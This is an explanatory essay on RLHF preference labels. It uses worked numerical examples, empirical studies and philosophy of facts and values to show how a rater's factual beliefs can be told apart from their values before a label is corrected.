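# Separating facts from values in a preference label before correcting it

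## What does a preference label contain, and why separate its parts before correcting it?

A preference label is a record that a person judged one option better than another. Companies that build AI chatbots collect many of these labels. A rater reads two answers to the same question and marks the one they think is better, and the company then trains the chatbot to give more answers like the ones raters chose. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

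The rater's choice depends partly on the label's factual component, which is what the rater believes about the options, such as whether an answer is accurate or what would happen to someone who followed it. The choice also depends on how much the rater cares about each of those things, which is the evaluative component. Evidence can show that a belief is false, but it can't show in the same way that somebody minds a sore throat too much. So a developer who wants to repair mistaken labels needs to know which component the mistake is in before changing anything.

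A single label rarely shows how much of the preference came from the rater's factual beliefs and how much from their values. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the statistics behind the method, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbot answers. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources, and the rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The rater may have known that Ramaphosa held the office, or may have had no idea and liked the full sentence and the cautious tone. The dataset would contain the same row either way. A rater who cared only about accuracy, but thought Zuma was still president, would have chosen the other answer.

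### How labels train a reward model

In standard RLHF, the developer first uses the labels to train a separate model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The developer usually builds it by replacing the final layer of an existing language model with a small component that outputs one number. The reward model scores both answers in each labelled pair, and training adjusts it so that the chosen answer tends to score higher. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

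The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

Two equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 point gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 points gives 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to each actual choice. The loss is about 0.13 if the reward model gave 0.88 to the answer the rater chose, and about 2.1 if it gave 0.88 to the answer the rater rejected, so confident mistakes have a large effect on the scores. According to a textbook with the same title as the survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most preference tuning of AI systems relies on this model for turning scores into probabilities. The textbook also notes that only the difference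 between scores matters. Adding 10 points to every answer changes no probability, so one option can always be set at zero.

Nothing in the formula represents the rater's reasons. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, a score is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that the language model computes from the text (4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B). These features describe the answer as the network represents it, which may be quite different from how the rater understood it. If the rater was misinformed, the reward model attaches the rater's approval to the wrong features.

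In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) assume that a person cares about a set of features and gives each one a weight. The true worth of an outcome is the sum, over all features, of how strongly each is actually present times its weight. The person's feedback is the same sum, except that it uses how strongly the person *believes* each feature to be present.

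score = sum over features of (believed amount × weight)

In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched a video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it seemed to be holding the ball from the camera's angle. Their weights were fine, since they did want the ball grasped, but their believed amount of grasping was wrong. A learner that accounted for this error could attribute their approval to grasping and stop rewarding a hand that only hovers in front of the ball.

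The sum is a simplification, since people may not add up features this way and may not have access to their own weights. It is still the easiest way to see what correcting a label involves.

### Two raters and a medicine

In an invented example, a person with a mild illness asks a chatbot what to do. Response A recommends a medicine. Response B recommends waiting, and we set its score at 0. The medicine actually shortens the illness by half a day. Both raters know about its side effects and agree that they lower A's score by 1 point.

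Rater 1 believes the medicine saves 3 days of illness and values each day saved at 1 point, so response A scores 3 × 1 − 1 = 2 for rater 1. Rater 2 correctly believes it saves 0.5 days and values each day at 6 points, perhaps because she loses pay when she stays home. For her, response A scores 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2. Both raters choose the medicine with probability 0.88, so their labels don't distinguish them.

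Replacing Rater 1's false belief with the truth, without changing the values, lowers the rater's score to 0.5 × 1 − 1 = −0.5 and the probability of choosing the medicine to 0.38. Rater 2 had no false belief, so Rater 2's score and probability stay the same.

| | Believed days saved | Value of a day | Score of A | Chooses A | Score of A, belief corrected | Chooses A, belief corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
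| Rater 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Rater 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.88 |

The right-hand columns describe the corrected label, an estimate of the label the rater would give if the false belief were replaced and their values stayed the same. Aiming for this label is a choice. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if he values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health, and leaves the question open. The argument for the corrected label is that rater 1 wanted three fewer days of illness, which the medicine does not provide.

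Real raters face choices much like this one. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, showed 100 adults in Bangalore pairs of chatbot transcripts about three common complaints. For a cold, one chatbot followed clinical guidelines and recommended rest, fluids and steam, with paracetamol for a higher fever. The other prescribed five days of antibiotics, which don't work against colds but are often prescribed by doctors in India. Across the three complaints, a majority preferred the chatbot that over-prescribed. The researchers then showed another 100 people a version that added a short note to the guideline advice. For the cold, the note explained that antibiotics treat bacterial infections. Preferences shifted towards the guideline advice.

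Part of this shift probably came from people like rater 1 changing their minds once they had the facts. But the note on colds also told people that the recommended treatment was preferred to antibiotics, which is an endorsement as well as a fact, and some participants may have deferred to it. We also can't tell from a shift in the majority whether the people who still wanted the stronger treatment were misinformed or, like rater 2, had their own reasons.

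### What goes wrong without the separation

Suppose a project collects labels from equal numbers of people like rater 1 and rater 2, and keeps them all. The reward model learns that the medicine leads by 2 points. If the false belief were corrected, the two groups would choose the medicine 88% and 38% of the time, or 63% on average, a lead of only about 0.5 points. Collecting more labels from the same people doesn't close the gap between 2 and 0.5.

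A learner that tries to infer each rater's values can do even more damage. If it assumes that everyone knew the true figure of half a day, it has to explain rater 1's score of 2 by the weight alone, and the only weight that fits is 6 points a day. It has then mistaken rater 1's factual error about one medicine for part of rater 1's values, and it applies the same weight to other questions. For a stronger drug that truly saves one day but has side effects that subtract 3 points, the learner predicts that rater 1 will give a score of 3 and choose the drug over waiting with probability 0.95. A correctly informed rater 1 would give it −2 and choose it with probability 0.12.

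Discarding both labels removes rater 2's, even though rater 2 made no error. It also loses evidence about rater 1's values, which the label provides when combined with the belief behind it. The loss is unlikely to affect all raters equally. If a project discards every choice of the medicine as suspect, it loses data from people who most want a quick recovery faster than from people who don't mind waiting.

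In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the raters whose answers were most inconsistent. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They didn't filter for false beliefs. They conclude that unreliable answers had been distorting the data, which may well be right. But a filter with effects this large would distort the data just as much if it removed people for having unusual values.

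The remaining shortcut is to overwrite both labels with an expert's answer. An expert who knows the true figure of half a day and values a day at 1 point would answer "wait". For rater 1 this is roughly right but too certain, because a corrected rater 1 would still choose the medicine 38% of the time. For rater 2 it is wrong, because it replaces her value of 6 points a day with the expert's 1. The expert knows more than she does about the medicine but nothing about how bad a day in bed is for her.

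Overwriting already happens in medical evaluation. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 comparisons in which clinicians chose the better of two chatbot answers and also scored answers for accuracy and harmlessness, from −2 to +2. The choices were a poor guide to safety. The model that clinicians preferred most received a failing harmlessness score in 18.0% of ratings, while a model near the bottom of the preference ranking received one in 6.8%, although the models were not all tested on the same cases, so this is not a fair comparison. Elhassan and colleagues then built an adjusted ranking by flipping the label whenever a clinician had scored the rejected answer higher on either accuracy or harmlessness.

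This rule may be a sensible precaution for a hospital choosing a chatbot, but it is an imprecise way to correct facts. A clinician might find one answer slightly safer and the other far more accurate, and prefer the more accurate one after weighing safety against accuracy. The rule would reverse that label too, even though it wasn't based on a false belief. Even the harmlessness score combines a prediction of what would happen to the patient with a judgment of how bad that would be, and the two are often hard to separate.

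### Inattention and random error

Bad labels can come from random error as well as from false beliefs, and the remedies differ. The Bradley–Terry formula already includes random error, so Rater 2 will choose waiting about 12 times in 100 even with the same beliefs and values. Over many labels, these errors average out. Ghafouri and colleagues note that pooling labels works when raters understand the question in the same way, hold stable views, and answer through an interface that doesn't distort them. But pooling can't remove a false belief that all the raters share. If ten thousand raters all believe in the three days, they will choose the medicine 88% of the time, and the average will look very reliable.

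An inattentive rater has no belief about the medicine to correct, because he hasn't taken in what the responses recommend. His errors aren't necessarily random. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that changes in a rater's state during the work distort labels systematically, and that the distortion carries over into the reward model. For example, if a tired rater starts picking whichever answer is longer, his labels will seem to show that he prefers long answers.

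*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) examines 100 labels from Anthropic-HH, a widely used preference dataset, that a statistical method had flagged as the most biased towards length. The chosen answers often contained factual errors, and the rejected answers were more accurate. It is unclear whether the raters believed the false statements or never read that far. People don't always believe false statements, since participants in *But it sounded confident*, a study of how users judge medical advice from chatbots, often, though not always, recognised inaccurate advice as incorrect.

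Attention checks help screen out inattentive raters, but they don't correct false beliefs. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a self-driving car driving well and others the car crashing, then asked them to compare videos of its driving. The checks included pairs in which one car drove normally while the other crashed or ran a red light, and the researchers dropped anyone who did not strongly and confidently prefer the good driving. These and other quality filters cut the sample from 259 participants to 146. Among those who passed, the people who had seen the crash beforehand still leaned more towards cautious driving (p = 0.015, a small effect), so beliefs about the car affected the labels even when raters were paying attention.

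A project can partly tell the cases apart by asking raters again. Rater 1 would probably repeat the choice and, if asked how much time the medicine saves, say three days. A random slip would usually not recur, and an inattentive rater might not remember that a medicine was mentioned. The answers need some caution, since people sometimes hold or report a belief because it suits the choice they want to make.

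A correction succeeds if it removes the false belief's effect on the label and preserves the difference in values between raters. In the example, rater 1's label has to move from 2 to −0.5, while rater 2's stays at 2. A day is still worth 1 point to rater 1 and 6 to rater 2. Changing both labels to −0.5 would remove the error and produce perfect agreement, but rater 2's label would no longer reflect her values.

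## Which parts of a judgment count as factual?

In the medicine example, the factual component was a single number, the days of illness that the medicine saves. But a rater who compares two real answers relies on many beliefs. These beliefs fall into four kinds, and checking each kind requires different evidence.

Some factual parts of a judgment are beliefs about what the response says. A rater might reject a response because she thinks it recommends two tablets a day, when it recommends one. Anyone can settle this by rereading the response. Implications are harder to settle, since an answer that never mentions doctors may leave some readers thinking they don't need one. A project team can find out by asking a sample of readers what they took the answer to mean.

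The rater also has beliefs about whether the response's claims are true, such as the claim that the medicine shortens the illness. The evidence for these claims comes from outside the text, such as from clinical trials for a medicine or official records for a president's name.

A rater's beliefs about what would happen if someone acted on the response also count as factual. A response can be entirely true and still lead to harm. For example, an answer might correctly give the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, and the user might take that dose along with a cold remedy that also contains paracetamol. Whether a rater is right to expect this depends on how people behave as well as on pharmacology. Checking it would require following up people who received similar advice, and the result would usually be a frequency, such as 3 users in 1,000, rather than a yes or no.

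Raters often judge on behalf of somebody else, so they also need beliefs about what other people would want. A rater who enjoys long explanations may choose the short answer because she thinks most users prefer it. This belief is about values, but it is factual. A survey of users could show that it is false, though not whether users ought to get what they prefer. Thacher (2014), in *Perils of Value Neutrality*, raises a similar problem with Tom Tyler's research on fairness at work and in the law. Tyler found that people cooperate with authorities whose procedures they consider fair, and he let his survey respondents decide what counted as fair. Thacher points out that managers might get the same cooperation by tricking employees into believing that procedures are fair. Similarly, a survey can show whether users find an answer respectful, but the answer might be manipulative even if they do.

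### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Labelling forms often ask whether an answer is harmful, misleading or toxic. A rater who ticks one of those boxes both describes the answer and criticizes it. Philosophers call words like these "thick" and contrast them with "thin" words such as "good" and "wrong", which evaluate without describing much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "selfish" as an example. Calling an act selfish normally criticizes it, but the word applies only if the person put her own interests ahead of other people's.

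Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, uses words such as "cruel", his main example, to argue against a strict division between facts and values. A parent who calls a child's teacher very cruel has already criticized him and doesn't need to add that he is a bad teacher. But a historian can also write that a king was exceptionally cruel simply to describe his reign. If every judgment had to be either factual or evaluative, it would be hard to classify one that uses "cruel".

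The philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that we can split a thick word into a neutral description and an attitude towards the thing described, so that "cruel" would mean roughly "causes deep suffering" plus "and that is wrong". Putnam replies that this description picks out the wrong acts. Surgeons who operated before anaesthetics caused terrible pain, but they weren't normally being cruel. Someone who deliberately leads a talented young person into a wasted life may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain. Putnam adds that "suffering" isn't a neutral word either, and concludes that nobody can state the descriptive part of "cruel" without using the word or a synonym.

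John McDowell makes a related argument. If a neutral description covered exactly the acts that people call cruel, an outsider who didn't understand why cruelty matters could use it to predict how people would apply the word in new cases. McDowell thinks this is impossible. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the argument doesn't show that thick words lack separate factual and evaluative parts. "Selfish" might mean "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first", where the speaker's values help determine which instances count. On that view, the two parts are distinct, although no neutral phrase could replace the whole word.

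A labelling project should give up on finding a neutral synonym for "harmful", but it can still ask narrower questions that evidence could answer and record what the answers leave open.

| Rating term | Narrower factual questions | What the answers leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | What injuries could follow, how often, how severe, and to whom, compared with the other response? | How much risk the benefits justify, and whether offence counts as harm |
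| Misleading | What do readers believe after reading it, and is that belief false? | How many readers, and how large an error, are enough |
| Toxic | Does it contain a slur from a given list? Is it aimed at a real person? Do the people it describes feel insulted? | Whether the insult was deserved, and whose reactions should count |

"Harmful" has the same problem as "cruel". Chemotherapy causes nausea and hair loss, but few raters would call an answer harmful for recommending it to someone whose cancer it could cure. Raters can also agree that something is harmful but have different reasons. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of how people judge the safety of AI-generated images, annotators marked one image "sexual" 19 times, "stereotype" 18 times and "not harmful" 4 times. A dataset that recorded only "harmful" would lose the difference between the two complaints.

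"Misleading" comes closest to being a factual label, because a project can test what readers believe before and after they see an answer. Suppose a chatbot says a medicine shortens an illness "by up to three days". This may be literally true even if the average is half a day, but a test would show how many readers came away expecting three days. Raters may still disagree about whether it is misleading to give a frightened patient only the encouraging half of the statistics. Putnam imagined a society of strict utilitarians who would tell any lie that increased total happiness, and who would stop calling a kind lie dishonest. Thacher uses the story to show that people with different values can describe the same events differently without anyone stating a falsehood. A rater who shared some of the utilitarians' outlook might not call the partial statistics misleading.

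Of the descriptions a rater might tick, "toxic" leaves the most undecided about whether a reply is good. Hare tells of a schoolboy who hit a classmate for spitting in his face. When the teacher called the spitting rude, the first boy grinned and conceded to his classmate that it was rude. Hare thought this showed that a person can call something rude without condemning it. Putnam prefers to say that rudeness always counts against an act but something else can outweigh it. Either way, a rater may tick "toxic" for a furious reply to a racist and still think it was the better reply, so the tick doesn't show how much the toxicity mattered to her.

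### What a detailed definition can settle

A project can try to remove the rater's values by supplying a definition. Some of the prompts in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (2024) tell a language model to mark a text as toxic only if it satisfies a definition in the prompt. Labeling then requires what the philosopher Ernest Nagel called a characterizing judgment, a judgment about whether something meets a standard. He contrasted this with an appraising judgment about whether the standard is a good one. A scientist can find that an animal is anaemic without deploring the condition. But the choice of definition still depends on values. Thacher objects that medical researchers would be doing bad medical research if they defined anaemia in a way that didn't pick out an undesirable condition.

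Berlin and Swanda (2026), who work at Cisco, which sells AI security products, applied this approach extensively in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They replaced paragraph-length definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with long documents of decision rules and worked examples. The one for harassment runs to over 300 lines. Language models from several companies then labelled a sample of real ChatGPT conversations under both versions. With the short definitions, pairs of models disagreed on between 2 and 66 conversations per 1,000, depending on the models and the category. With the long ones, the stronger models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000, and in the best case disagreement fell by a factor of 57.

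With both the short and long definitions, Berlin and Swanda had the models label a user's intent separately from the content in the conversation. A single "harassment" label would merge the two. A user who asks for a defamatory message about a coworker shows harassing intent even if the chatbot refuses. A user who innocently asks for a summary of a forum thread may receive harassing content.

Disagreement dropped because the long documents ruled explicitly on borderline cases, and many of those rulings are value judgments. Cisco's earlier documents contradicted each other on whether criticizing a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment, so the team debated the question and wrote down a decision. Models given the opposite decision might have agreed with each other just as often, so their agreement shows that the rule is clear but not whether it is a good one.

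The same caution applies to how Berlin and Swanda interpret human disagreement. On a separate set of test conversations, human annotators read the same documents as the models. Three annotators were not unanimous about intent to commit non-violent crime in 301 cases per 1,000, compared with 84 for three models. In cases where the human and model majorities differed, the researchers found that people had flagged death threats with no identifiable target, which the rules exclude. They treat this as a failure to apply the rules, which is accurate, but some annotators may have understood the rule and thought a death threat is harmful whoever it is aimed at.

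### How much evidence is enough

Even a narrow factual question can involve values, because someone has to decide when the evidence is sufficient. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this decision is part of science. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk.

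Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, extends the argument to how scientists record data. In a study published in 1978, researchers fed rats different doses of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about the cancer rates. Classifying a doubtful slide as cancerous risks making dioxin look too dangerous and causing needless regulation, while classifying it as healthy risks making dioxin look too safe. Douglas argues that scientists have to weigh these outcomes when they can't be sure.

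Labelling has the same problem. Suppose a chatbot recommends a herbal remedy, and a nurse and a pharmacist both think that there is a 4% chance that the remedy damages the liver at normal doses. The form asks whether the response is unsafe. Each of them can make two mistakes, missing a real danger or raising a false alarm. If they want to keep the expected cost of their mistakes as low as possible, they should answer "unsafe" when

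probability of damage > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

The nurse has looked after patients with liver failure and considers a missed danger 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Her threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%, so she answers "unsafe". The pharmacist has seen patients abandon useful treatments after groundless warnings, and considers a missed danger only 9 times as bad. His threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, so he doesn't answer "unsafe". They hold the same factual belief and give opposite answers to what looks like a factual question. If a project treated the pharmacist's answer as an error and changed it, it would replace his values with the nurse's.

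Rudner's argument implies that both of them would still make a value judgment if we asked only for the probability and left out the word "unsafe". He pointed out that someone who reports a probability of 4% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 4%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Douglas agrees that estimating the uncertainty only moves the value judgment to an earlier step. She adds that scientists often can't estimate it well. Studies of rare cancers rely on death certificates, for example, and nobody knows exactly how often these list the wrong cause.

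*Epistemic Virtues*, an essay on the logic of scientific inference, denies that Rudner established his conclusion. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele grants that critics have rightly faulted Rudner's reasoning but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because of the form in which they must report their results. A rater who can only choose between two buttons is in a similar position.

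Asking labellers for the probability still helps a good deal. The nurse and the pharmacist don't need to agree on exactly 4%, because they would give the same answers if the true figure were 2% or 8%. The judgment that Rudner found behind the estimate matters mainly when the estimate is close to somebody's threshold. Asking for probabilities also exposes a misuse of values that Douglas rules out. On her account, values may determine how much evidence a person requires, but not replace it. The pharmacist may reasonably want a higher probability before he calls the remedy unsafe, but he shouldn't report a probability of zero just because he wants his patients to keep taking it.

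### A useful distinction without a sharp line

Putnam still allows for a distinction between facts and values. One of his section headings reads "A distinction is not a dichotomy", and he writes that ordinary distinctions have ranges of application, so it shouldn't surprise us if they don't always apply. He rejects the idea that every judgment must fall on one side or the other, with values beyond the reach of rational argument. A project can accept his argument and still distinguish the number of days a medicine saves from the value of a day. It should also accept that the evaluative component is open to discussion. Someone might persuade rater 2 that she worries too much about lost pay, but that would change her mind about what matters rather than correct a fact.

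In *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, a chapter written with Marino and Becker, the sociologist Allan Mazur argues that we only need to separate blatant value statements from the facts. Values that all sides share, or that are too subtle to affect the decision, can stay mixed in. In a dispute over a nuclear power plant, for example, people can ask how many cancers a year the plant will cause, and separately how many they should accept in exchange for the electricity. They can leave in the assumption that cancer is bad, because all sides share it.

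Mazur thought vague wording was a greater obstacle. To disprove a claim that a pollutant "can cause" harm, opponents would have to prove that it never does. A claim that aircraft exhaust would reduce ozone by "up to" 20% is correct even if the reduction is barely above zero. He proposed that a neutral referee work with both sides until they had a list of claims that evidence could confirm or refute.

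Mazur tried this in the 1970s in a dispute over high-voltage power lines. Marino and Becker were the main scientific critics of the lines, and four other experts had argued that the electromagnetic fields were not hazardous. The critics' original list included the claim that such fields "can cause biological effects" in people. After Mazur passed on the other side's objections, they rewrote it to predict that people exposed to the field of a specified type of line, for as little as five years, would differ from unexposed people in growth, signs of stress and other measurable ways. Two of the four experts found this specific enough to disagree with. Another still thought it almost impossible to judge, and suggested specifying the field's strength and every measurement in advance. The exchange also corrected the critics' belief that one opponent considered biological effects impossible, as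 he told Mazur that he didn't.

The experts who supported the lines then refused to debate the revised claims, partly because they feared that the publicity would help their opponents. This was a single case, and two of the people who reported it had been parties to the dispute. But it suggests that hostile experts can agree on what they disagree about. A labelling project could clarify a rater's comment that an answer "could be dangerous" in the same way, by asking which injury the rater has in mind and how many users out of 1,000 would suffer it. Later experiments provide evidence on whether combining the answers to such questions gives the same judgment that people make directly.

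### A test for a demonstrably false belief

A demonstrably false belief contradicts evidence strong enough to settle the question for people with different values. Leaving aside who should have the authority to apply it, a project could turn this definition into four questions:

1. Can we state the belief so that it is clear what observation would contradict it?
2. Does the rater accept that statement as what they meant?
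3. Do independent observations contradict it?
4. Would they convince even a person who would lose a great deal by wrongly giving the belief up?

The belief is demonstrably false only if all four answers are yes. For the third question, Douglas describes two useful kinds of support. One is agreement between observers who haven't consulted each other, which is enough for beliefs about a response's content. The other is agreement between different methods, which matters more for beliefs about causes. She warns that neither guarantees accuracy.

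The fourth question deals with inductive risk, and requires more than everyone giving the same answer. If the chance that the herbal remedy damages the liver rose from 4% to 15%, the nurse and the pharmacist would both answer "unsafe". But the belief that the remedy is harmless to the liver would still have an 85% chance of being true, so it would be absurd to call it demonstrably false. Someone else might consider a false alarm 99 times as bad as a missed danger, perhaps because the remedy is the only treatment that works for her. By the same formula, she would want the probability of liver damage to be above 99% before answering "unsafe". Evidence that convinces her should convince the others too. The evidence doesn't have to convince someone who would reject any evidence, since that person is substituting a wish for evidence.

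The belief that Jacob Zuma is still president of South Africa passes this test and counts as demonstrably false. So does the belief that a response recommends two tablets a day when the text recommends one. Rater 1's belief that the medicine saves three days would pass if several good trials found that it saves between 0.2 and 0.8 days. A rater's belief that it saves 0.7 days would not be demonstrably false, even if the best estimate is 0.5.

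Rater 2's view that a day in bed is worth 6 points fails at the first question because no observation could contradict it. "This remedy can harm people" sounds factual but fails there too, because no number of unharmed patients would refute it. A project can't justify changing a label on the ground that such a belief is false, although failing the test doesn't make the belief true.

Many beliefs remain doubtful. A rater who thinks antibiotics "help" with a cold is demonstrably wrong if he means they cure it, but he might mean that a prescription reassures him, so the project has to ask. The classification of the dioxin slides is doubtful because qualified people disagreed about the same tissue. A belief that most users want a shorter answer might be false, but a survey in one country wouldn't settle it for a chatbot that people use in fifty. If a rater expects people who read a response to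 put off seeing a doctor, a follow-up study could test that, but until someone does one, the rater may be right.

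## Can beliefs and values be recovered from the labels alone?

A learner that sees only labels can't distinguish rater 1, who believes 3 days are saved and values each day at 1 point, from rater 2, who believes half a day is saved and values each day at 6 points. The labels reveal only the product of belief and value, which is 3 points for both raters before side effects, and many other pairs of numbers have the same product.

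| Believed days saved | Value of a day | Score of the medicine | Score if the belief is corrected to 0.5 days | Chance of choosing the medicine after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 2 | −0.85 | 0.30 |

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could in principle be used to determine it. Here all four rows fit the labels equally well, so neither the belief nor the value is identifiable. Developers often choose between models by holding back some labels and checking which model predicts them best. That test can't separate these rows, because they predict the same labels from the rater before the correction. They differ only in the label they predict after the correction, which nobody has observed.

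Asking about more medicines doesn't necessarily help. Even with twenty, a rater who overestimates every medicine's effect sixfold and values a day at 1 point will give the same labels as a well-informed rater who values a day at 6 points.

### What Armstrong and Mindermann proved

The problem extends beyond this multiplication. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer what people want from what they do, usually assuming that people pursue their goals well, with some random error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner could infer without that assumption.

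They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and false beliefs. Rater 1's planner, for instance, includes the belief that the medicine saves three days. The learner is given the resulting policy, which is what the person does in every situation, and searches for a planner and reward function that would produce it.

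Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy. So even if we knew exactly what someone would do in every situation, we couldn't rule out any reward function. Theorems like this, which show that a learner can't succeed without assumptions, are called "no free lunch" results.

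An AI that acts on a guess about the reward function could therefore do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the AI does, there is a reward function that the person's behaviour can't rule out and under which the AI falls short of the best possible result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Some of the decompositions that fit are absurd. Applied to a rater, Armstrong and Mindermann's three main examples would be:

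- The rater wants nothing, and gives these labels anyway.
- The rater wants to give exactly these labels, for their own sake, and succeeds every time.
- The rater wants to avoid giving exactly these labels, and fails every time.

The learner can also take any sensible account of a rater and reverse both what he wants and how he chooses. Rater 1 would then want a longer illness but always choose the option he thinks will shorten it.

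Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a learner can't rule out these explanations by preferring the simplest one, even though they seem contrived. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour can generate the policy with a short extra instruction to run one on the other, so no explanation that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three absurd explanations consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, which makes it about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing a sensible explanation adds only two minus signs, so a person's true goals and their exact opposite are about equally simple.

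They also conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would need to include that difference. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. If the conjecture is wrong, the true explanation might be as simple as the absurd ones, but we still couldn't identify it by preferring simpler explanations.

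### What the theorem assumes and what it leaves possible

The first theorem allows the planner to be any function from reward functions to policies. The simplicity results also depend on a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number take little code. Somebody could design a language in which the true explanation was the shortest program, but they would have to know that explanation first. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann sketch why counting a program's running time as well as its length wouldn't solve the problem either.

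They also assume that the learner observes only behaviour. In another appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, three kings and two tens, but Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he is ahead. She makes the same call in both cases, although her goals and her beliefs about who is winning are opposite. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might be able to tell which account is right. Watching her play when she knew Bob's cards would also help, though the observer would still be relying on assumptions about how people behave.

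Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative. They concern what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone can't establish them. People often agree about what somebody else wants, so they must share some of these assumptions. The theorem doesn't settle whether a few modest assumptions, with enough data, would let a machine infer what somebody wants.

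Standard RLHF already relies on some assumptions. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people choose the option they score higher more often than not, which rules out a rater who always picks what he hates. If we also assume that scores depend only on days of illness and side effects, we rule out a rater who gives these labels for their own sake. All four rows of the table are consistent with both assumptions. The people running a labelling project can therefore dismiss the absurd cases fairly safely and still not know whether rater 1 is misinformed or wants to get well quickly.

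### The same problem in decision theory

Economists met this problem when they tried to infer beliefs from bets. If someone will pay up to $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow, they seem to think the chance of rain is 10%. The statistician Leonard Savage formalized this idea in 1954. A person whose choices meet his conditions acts as though she weights the utility of what she would receive in each state of the world by that state's probability, then picks the option with the highest total. Savage derived a single set of probabilities from her choices, but he assumed that utility is state-independent, meaning that $100 is worth as much to her if it rains as if it doesn't. As *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016) recounts, the economists Jacques Drèze and Robert Aumann pointed out that without this assumption, more than one set of probabilities can fit the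 same choices.

The reason is the same as for the raters. If we double the probability of a state and halve the utility of everything that happens in it, the product doesn't change. In general, a different set of probabilities fits the same choices as long as

new utility in a state = old utility in that state × (old probability / new probability)

Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives an example adapted from Aumann's letters to Savage. A man is paralysed by Guillain–Barré syndrome, a neurological condition, and his wife privately thinks that he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. An insurer offers a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she will pay at most $10,000 for it. An economist who assumed state-independent utility would infer that she sees a 10% chance of paralysis and a 90% chance of recovery. In fact she turns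 down a higher price because money would be worth much more to her if he recovered and they could spend it together. At a price of $10,000, she would lose that amount if he recovers and gain $90,000 if he doesn't, so she is indifferent when

0.1 × 10,000 × value of a dollar if he recovers = 0.9 × 90,000 × value of a dollar if he doesn't

This holds if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he is well. The figure is extreme, but a smaller difference would also distort the estimate.

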